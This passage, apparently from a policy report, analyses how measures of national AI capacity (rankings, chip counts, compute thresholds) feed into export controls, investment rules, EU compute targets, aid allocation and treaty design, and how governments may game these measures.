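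Adjustable weights make that decision visible. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), research director Vanessa Parli presents them as the tool's distinctive feature. A user who cares only about building models can set the weights on public opinion and internet speed to zero and see how the ranking changes. This improves on a fixed ranking, but adjusting the weights doesn't change the scale, and in the worked example both changing the weights and taking logarithms changed the winner. A minister's staff could also adjust the weights until their country ranks well.

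Rank ranges show the results of many methodological choices at once, so users can't pick only the choice that gives the result they want. For most readers they are the best option. "Between 40th and 72nd" is harder to misuse than "42nd" and takes little more space. However, the index maker has to test the full range of reasonable choices, because testing only small changes produces narrow ranges.

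Levy Yeyati goes further and proposes an index that doesn't rank countries. Every country would measure the same foundations, such as digital infrastructure and skills, and then choose modules that match its own aims, such as research, productivity or social protection. Uruguay could track its progress on digital government without having to outrank Estonia. This would suit a government planning its own policy and reduce the temptation to chase ranks. The index would be of little use for comparing countries because each would choose its own modules, so the proposal keeps a conventional composite alongside it.

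## Laws and policies that depend on national AI capacity

An index without ranks may help Uruguay plan, but a law that treats countries differently has to sort them into groups. Governments use measures of AI capacity to restrict what a country can obtain, set national targets, choose who receives aid, and decide who must join or obey an agreement. The most harmful mistake depends on the use. A restriction fails when it misses the buyer it targets, while an aid programme fails when it overlooks a country in need. A government also gains from a high count of its chips if it has a target to meet, and from a low count if it faces a treaty limit.

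### Country tiers and chip caps

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export rules for advanced AI chips and the most powerful closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, said the aim was to keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the framework's three tiers.

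| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost none |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland | A cap per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

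The cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. The cap was therefore equivalent to just under 50,000 H100s, the figure in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). TPP also avoids some of the problems caused by different number formats. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but each has half as many bits, so its TPP is the same.

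According to Gibson Dunn, Tier 2 countries had in common only that the United States thought they hadn't yet adopted strong enough controls on chips and computing power. Tier 2 included Switzerland and Singapore, which have the most AI authors and inventors per person in Stanford HAI's data. Their placement makes sense for a rule against diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of chips to a forbidden user, but the tiers didn't rank countries by AI capacity.

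The cap on chips was a crude way to account for national AI capacity. It allowed Luxembourg one chip for every 13 people and India one for every 28,000. It also counted only new purchases, not the chips a country already had.

The exceptions could allow more imports than the cap itself. Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without counting toward the country's cap of 50,000, so 30 buyers could together exceed that number. A company that passed a security review could buy up to 320,000 over two years, also outside the cap, so one such company would have raised a country's possible purchases to 370,000. BIS set this larger allowance to stay about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, so the limit's effectiveness depended on the accuracy of that forecast.

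The framework used a different measure for trusted companies from Tier 1, based on the share of a company's own computing power in each place. These companies could put at most 25% outside Tier 1 and 7% in any one Tier 2 country, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents could therefore have placed 140,000 in Malaysia, nearly three times the national cap. This measure fits the aim of keeping frontier training at home much better than a flat cap, because it limits where the largest owners can build.

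The most serious risk was that chips would reach China, and a uniform cap was a blunt way to prevent it. The cap treated Switzerland and Malaysia alike, although the trade records that suggest possible smuggling concern Malaysia. The Trump administration objected to the burden on companies and to the damage done by downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the administration told officials not to enforce the framework, so the caps were never tested in practice.

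### The 2026 rule counts the user

The framework stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule removed most of it on 19 November 2026. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from China or other embargoed countries. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

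Renting computing power had been a large gap in the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the controls on physical shipments.

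The change replaces counting chips by location with counting them by user, and no national totals exist by user. In the hypothetical case of a Chinese company renting 50,000 H100s in Malaysia from a Singaporean owner, the rental is about 66 times the threshold, so a small error in counting the chips would not matter. But the Chinese company could escape the rule by renting through a shell company with hidden owners, if the seller doesn't know who the real customer is.

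Operators could also stay under the threshold by splitting work across unconnected data centres. The rule adds data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance work as one system, so twenty unconnected sites with 700 H100s each could serve Chinese customers without passing the threshold. These sites would be poorly suited to training one large model but quite useful for running finished ones, so the threshold limits training better than it limits everyday use.

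The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Two identical server halls in Johor could therefore face different rules if only one belongs to a US-headquartered company. These countries were listed because of the risk of diversion, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used. Singapore's government replied that it was a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law and did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Because the rule covers whole countries, licensing officers must distinguish legitimate buyers, such as a Singaporean hospital, from smugglers' front companies.

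Details may still change because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

### Which Chinese companies Americans may fund

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule has to define an AI company because investors need to know which deals are illegal. The version that took effect in January 2025 covers companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and classifies them by what they develop rather than what their websites claim.

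| What the Chinese company develops | Consequence for an American investor |
|---|---|
| An AI system exclusively or intentionally for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The investment is illegal |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequences | The investment is illegal |
| Another AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations, or intended for cybersecurity or the control of robots | The investor must notify the Treasury |

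A parent company that does none of this work itself is still covered if it holds a stake in such developers and gets more than half of its revenue from them. The rule adds the developers' shares together. For example, if a Chinese holding company has revenue of $100 million, of which one AI subsidiary earns $30 million and another $25 million, it is covered because the two together account for 55%, even though neither passes 50% alone. The same test applies to profit, capital expenditure and operating costs, so a company can be covered even if its AI business earns little.

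This definition avoids some errors of the company lists. It excludes a payroll firm that adds "AI" to its website but covers Alibaba, because Alibaba develops the Qwen models. Americans can still buy Alibaba's listed shares under a separate exception. The weak point is the compute threshold, because investors have to find out how much compute a private Chinese laboratory used. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would require notification on compute alone, and the investment would be illegal if the figure were two and a half times higher.

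For a security rule, missing a strong company is the more serious error, and it becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and told the Treasury to issue new regulations, which gives the Treasury a chance to revise the thresholds.

### Fifteen percent of what?

On 30 November 2026 the European Union's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, proposed that Europe have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026). The proposal is part of a blueprint that *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (The News International, 2026) describes as non-binding. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a coalition including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager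 had suggested the same share in September. The coalition's target was for AI computing capacity, which would exclude the ordinary servers that a target for all computing would include.

The next choice is whose computing power counts. The cases in this table are invented.

| Facility | Located in the EU | Owned by an EU company or government | Used by an EU company or government |
|---|---|---|---|
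| American cloud company's site in Spain, rented to an American laboratory | Yes | No | No |
| The same site, rented to a French laboratory | Yes | No | Yes |
| American cloud company's site in Norway, rented to a French laboratory | No | No | Yes |
| Finnish public supercomputer for European universities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the target counts capacity by location, Europe could meet it mostly by attracting American data centres. That would bring construction work and tax revenue but wouldn't necessarily give a European laboratory any more chips. Counting by ownership isn't a full answer either. Tran points out that a locally hosted system may still depend on foreign chips, software and updates, and that a government may have legal authority over a service without a practical way to change supplier. If the goal is independence, a European target should also measure how much essential work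 could move to another supplier within, say, six months.

The capacity Europe would need to meet a 15% share target depends on how much other countries build. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and all countries other than the United States and China together hosted about 18% of them. If world capacity grew by half each year until the end of 2030, it would reach 152 million, and Europe would need 23 million. If it doubled each year, Europe would need 96 million. Europe could also meet the target for a bad reason, such as a financial crisis that stopped construction in the United States and so raised Europe's share.

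Computing capacity is a poor measure of progress toward one of the blueprint's aims. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) describes a plan for Europe to lead in transforming the industries where AI has the most potential. A Bavarian factory can run its AI on chips in Iowa, so the share of manufacturers that use AI in production would be a better measure. Snabe has also said that Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If so, a single target for 2030 comes too late to guide the effort, and the plan also needs targets for 2027 and 2028. A change in how capacity is measured could also make the target obsolete, as happened with Europe's goal for AI investment.

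Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI aims to place the country in the top 15 in AI, according to Levy Yeyati. It is unclear from the wording which ranking counts, and fifteenth place means something different among 36 countries than among 195. A country can also improve and still miss such a target because others improve faster, or reach it because the index maker changes the method.

Workforce targets have the same gap. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Singapore wants 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. Stanford HAI counts 6,610 AI authors and inventors there, so under a strict definition that includes only these people, Singapore would have to more than double their number. Under a looser definition like LinkedIn's, Singapore could get much closer to the target without training anyone.

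### Finding countries that need help

The United Nations and the World Bank direct much of their aid using lists of countries that don't take AI into account. The UN defines least developed countries by income per person, health and education, and vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. The International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, looks first at income, with a limit of $1,325 per person in the 2026 financial year. These tests matter because the UN Secretary-General has called for a global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, which would need some way to choose among those countries.

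Income is a reasonable starting point for allocating help, but it leaves out a lot. Levy Yeyati predicted countries' index scores from their income per person and whether they were in Latin America and the Caribbean. These two factors explained 43% of the variation in the IMF's index of AI preparedness and 39% in Oxford's readiness index, but only 3% in Stanford's Vibrancy Tool. Countries in that region scored about six points lower on the IMF index than others with the same income. Allocating help by income alone would therefore tend to give them too little, unless their low scores come from poor measurement, as Levy Yeyati thinks they partly do.

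These results may be less precise than they look, because the regressions may use data that counts some countries more than once. For a related chart, Levy Yeyati reports 306 "countries" outside Latin America in the Oxford data. That is more than exist, so some must be repeats.

A measure of total AI activity would also be a bad way to decide which countries receive aid. India ranks third in the Vibrancy Tool, so it would be among the last to receive aid, although it has only 3.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people. A test based on income alone could exclude Uruguay and Panama, which the World Bank classes as high-income, even if their universities can afford little computing power.

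Agencies also study what each country lacks. The World Bank groups the foundations of AI under connectivity, compute, local data and skills. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology covers a country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure, and leads to recommendations instead of a rank. According to Levy Yeyati, the more closely an assessment fits local conditions, the harder it becomes to compare countries. This trade-off is easier to accept for aid, because a donor needs to know whether Malawi lacks electricity or engineers before it needs to know whether Malawi is worse off than Zambia.

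An aid programme should not overlook a country just because it has no data. If the programme filled gaps with the median, as the Vibrancy Tool does, it would pass over the places with the weakest statistics. An agency could instead send someone to look when data is missing. This would sometimes waste the cost of a visit, but that is a smaller mistake than leaving out a country that can't train its own doctors to use medical AI.

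### Who must join an agreement

The Diffusion Framework included a small example of an agreement based on capacity, in which governments gained access to compute by accepting duties. According to the White House, a government could double its cap to 100,000 chips if it aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. BIS could have checked the number of chips against its own licence records. Compliance with the policies would have been harder to check, since a government can pass an export law without enforcing it.

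Proposals for global agreements more often attach duties to a training run or a group of chips than to a country's total capacity. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, so almost every country with a research university would have something to declare. Such a low threshold avoids arguments about which countries are major AI powers, but it makes small hidden clusters the main problem for inspectors.

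National totals could decide when an agreement takes effect. The Paris climate agreement needed at least 55 countries, together producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, to ratify it. Suppose an AI treaty needed ratification by countries with at least 90% of the world's AI computing power. China could then block the treaty if it had more than 10%. Estimates of China's share at the end of 2025 range from 7% to 14%, so nobody could say whether it had a veto.

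Lowering the requirement to 80% removes the problem, because China couldn't block the treaty alone under any of these estimates and the United States could under all of them. Negotiators who know the range of error can often choose a threshold at which the error doesn't change who can block the treaty, although they may then have to accept a treaty without China, which would defeat much of its purpose.

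A treaty can also avoid the need for a definition by naming countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors, all of which must ratify it before it takes effect. The list makes clear which countries count, but the treaty is still not in force because several of them haven't ratified it. A fixed list also can't adapt to change, so an AI treaty that named the countries with large AI clusters in 2022 would probably have missed some that have built them since.

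A duty on large data centres is more practical than one on a country's total number of chips or its use of chips, because inspectors could verify it much more easily. Satellite images and power connections can reveal a large data centre, and a visit can confirm how many chips it has. Chip makers' sales records give a world total, but smuggling makes national totals uncertain. Inspectors can't see from outside who rents the chips or what the chips compute, so they would need the operator's records or monitoring on the chips.

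Holding a lot of compute also doesn't show that a government can meet its obligations. Prabhakar and colleagues leave national capacity out of their AI policy score and use it as context for judging which commitments a government can carry out. An agreement could make a similar distinction by basing a country's duties on its chips, and the help it gets with inspection on the size and skills of its regulator.

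### Do governments chase rankings?

Governments may change what they do when a measure has consequences. Levy Yeyati argues that they "invest for the index", spending on strategies, patents and showcase institutions because indexes reward them. The evidence for this varies widely between examples.

Saudi Arabia's strategy names a rank as a goal, which proves the aim but not that the government moved money to reach it. Levy Yeyati says the United Arab Emirates created AI ministries and hired foreign talent "among other reasons" to rise in the rankings. That motive is Levy Yeyati's interpretation, though the ministries do exist. A footnote gives anecdotal evidence that several Latin American countries published strategies, often in English, to be more visible in indexes, even where they had almost no budget to carry them out. Comparing the strategies with later spending could test this.

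The American example is weaker. Levy Yeyati suggests that the United States' high rank in the Tortoise index reinforces policies that favour venture capital. American venture capital is decades older than the index, so the rank is more likely a result of those policies than a cause of them. The claim that perceived gaps in readiness partly motivated the EU's AI Act also needs evidence from the people who drafted the Act.

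*Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023) compares seven indexes, three of them specifically about AI, and maps which organisations supplied their data. The AI indexes closely resembled older rankings of competitiveness, innovation and talent and took most of their data from existing measures. As a result, they presented AI policy mainly as a contest for talent and economic advantage, with less coverage of ethics and regulation. The study is good evidence of what the rankings recommend, but it can't show whether ministers followed those recommendations because it examined the ranking producers' reports and data, not governments' decisions.

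Erkkilä finds that AI indexes share data and ideas, which should push governments in the same direction. But in Levy Yeyati's comparison their scores agree only loosely, so a government can pick the index it likes. Both findings can be true, since two indexes can share a view of AI as economic competition and still weight patents and internet speed differently. Any one AI ranking therefore probably puts less pressure on governments than the phrase "invest for the index" suggests.

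The best evidence that rankings can influence government policy comes from outside AI. India's government set out to reach the top 50 of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which within India measured conditions only in Delhi and Mumbai. After reforms to several of the procedures that the ranking covered, India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The World Bank ended the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia and other countries. No AI index has yet had that much influence, but one could lead governments to target what it measures in the same way.

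Stronger evidence for AI would require comparing countries before and after an index added an indicator. Researchers could choose an indicator added in a known year, such as whether a country has a national AI strategy, and test whether ranked countries then published strategies sooner than similar unranked ones. They would also have to check budgets, because a funded strategy is a real policy even if a ranking prompted it.

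### When a rough measure is good enough

Governments can justifiably act on imperfect AI statistics when every reasonable estimate leads to the same decision. They already act on uncertain figures for growth and unemployment, and having no measure at all leaves decisions to guesswork or lobbying. The United States has several times China's computing power even if the highest smuggling estimate is right, so a policy that relies on an American lead doesn't need a better count, though a policy that depends on which country ranks third does.

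How sure a government needs to be before refusing a sale also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a buyer will pass chips to a forbidden user, *L* the harm from missing such a buyer and *C* the harm from refusing an honest one. Refusing does less harm on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is above *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). If missing a smuggler is nine times as harmful as refusing an honest buyer such as a hospital, a chance of smuggling above 10% is enough to refuse. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the chance should be above 50%. Rough data can support a decision in either case, but only if officials state how they weigh the two harms.

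The reply fails in two situations. One is when a small difference has a large effect, as with China's possible veto at 90%. A gradual rule helps here. For example, a fund could reduce its support as a country's capacity grows, so that a 2% measurement error changes the grant by about 2% instead of removing it.

A count becomes less reliable when policy depends on it and the people being measured can easily change it. A rough count of newly funded companies is a decent statistic while nobody has much reason to distort it. If a government paid regions for each AI company they had, firms would soon start describing themselves as AI companies on their websites. Chip counts are harder to manipulate, but a threshold for each data centre gives operators a reason to split large centres into smaller ones.

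### Choosing the measure and keeping it current

The figure in a law should follow from the law's purpose, even if a more famous figure is easier to find.

| Purpose | Measure that fits | Tempting but poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from a rival's laboratories | Compute by user and ultimate parent | A cap on each country where chips are located |
| Limit investment in a rival's advanced AI | What a company develops | A keyword list of AI companies |
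| Make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers | Compute that European users control and can move | All data centres in Europe |
| Spread AI through industry | Share of firms using AI in production | Number of AI start-ups |
| Help countries short of capacity | Local access to power, chips, data and skills | A country's rank in total AI activity |
| Monitor dangerous training | Chips at large sites open to inspection | A country's total of notable models |

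Whatever the measure, the government should publish the counting rule before the policy starts. For the European target, the rule should state whether Norway and Britain count, whether chips in storage count, and which number format is used to convert one type of chip into its equivalent in another. An independent body should be able to repeat the count, so that a government that is behind in 2029 cannot reach its target by redefining it.

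The published result should include a range. If Europe's share in 2030 came out at 14%, with a plausible range of 12% to 17%, nobody would know whether it had met the target. The rule should specify in advance what happens when the range includes the threshold. A restriction might apply as soon as the top of the range crosses the threshold, because missing a case is harmful. An aid programme might withdraw support only once the whole range is above its limit.

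Chip thresholds also need revision dates. The 50,000-chip cap equalled about 0.25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the same cap will equal about 0.04% at the end of 2027. A fixed cap therefore becomes much stricter even if the policy doesn't change. A yearly review would suit a chip threshold, and a review every two or three years might be enough for a measure of skills. When the method changes, the government should publish at least one year's figures under both the old and the new rule, so that readers don't mistake the change in method for progress.
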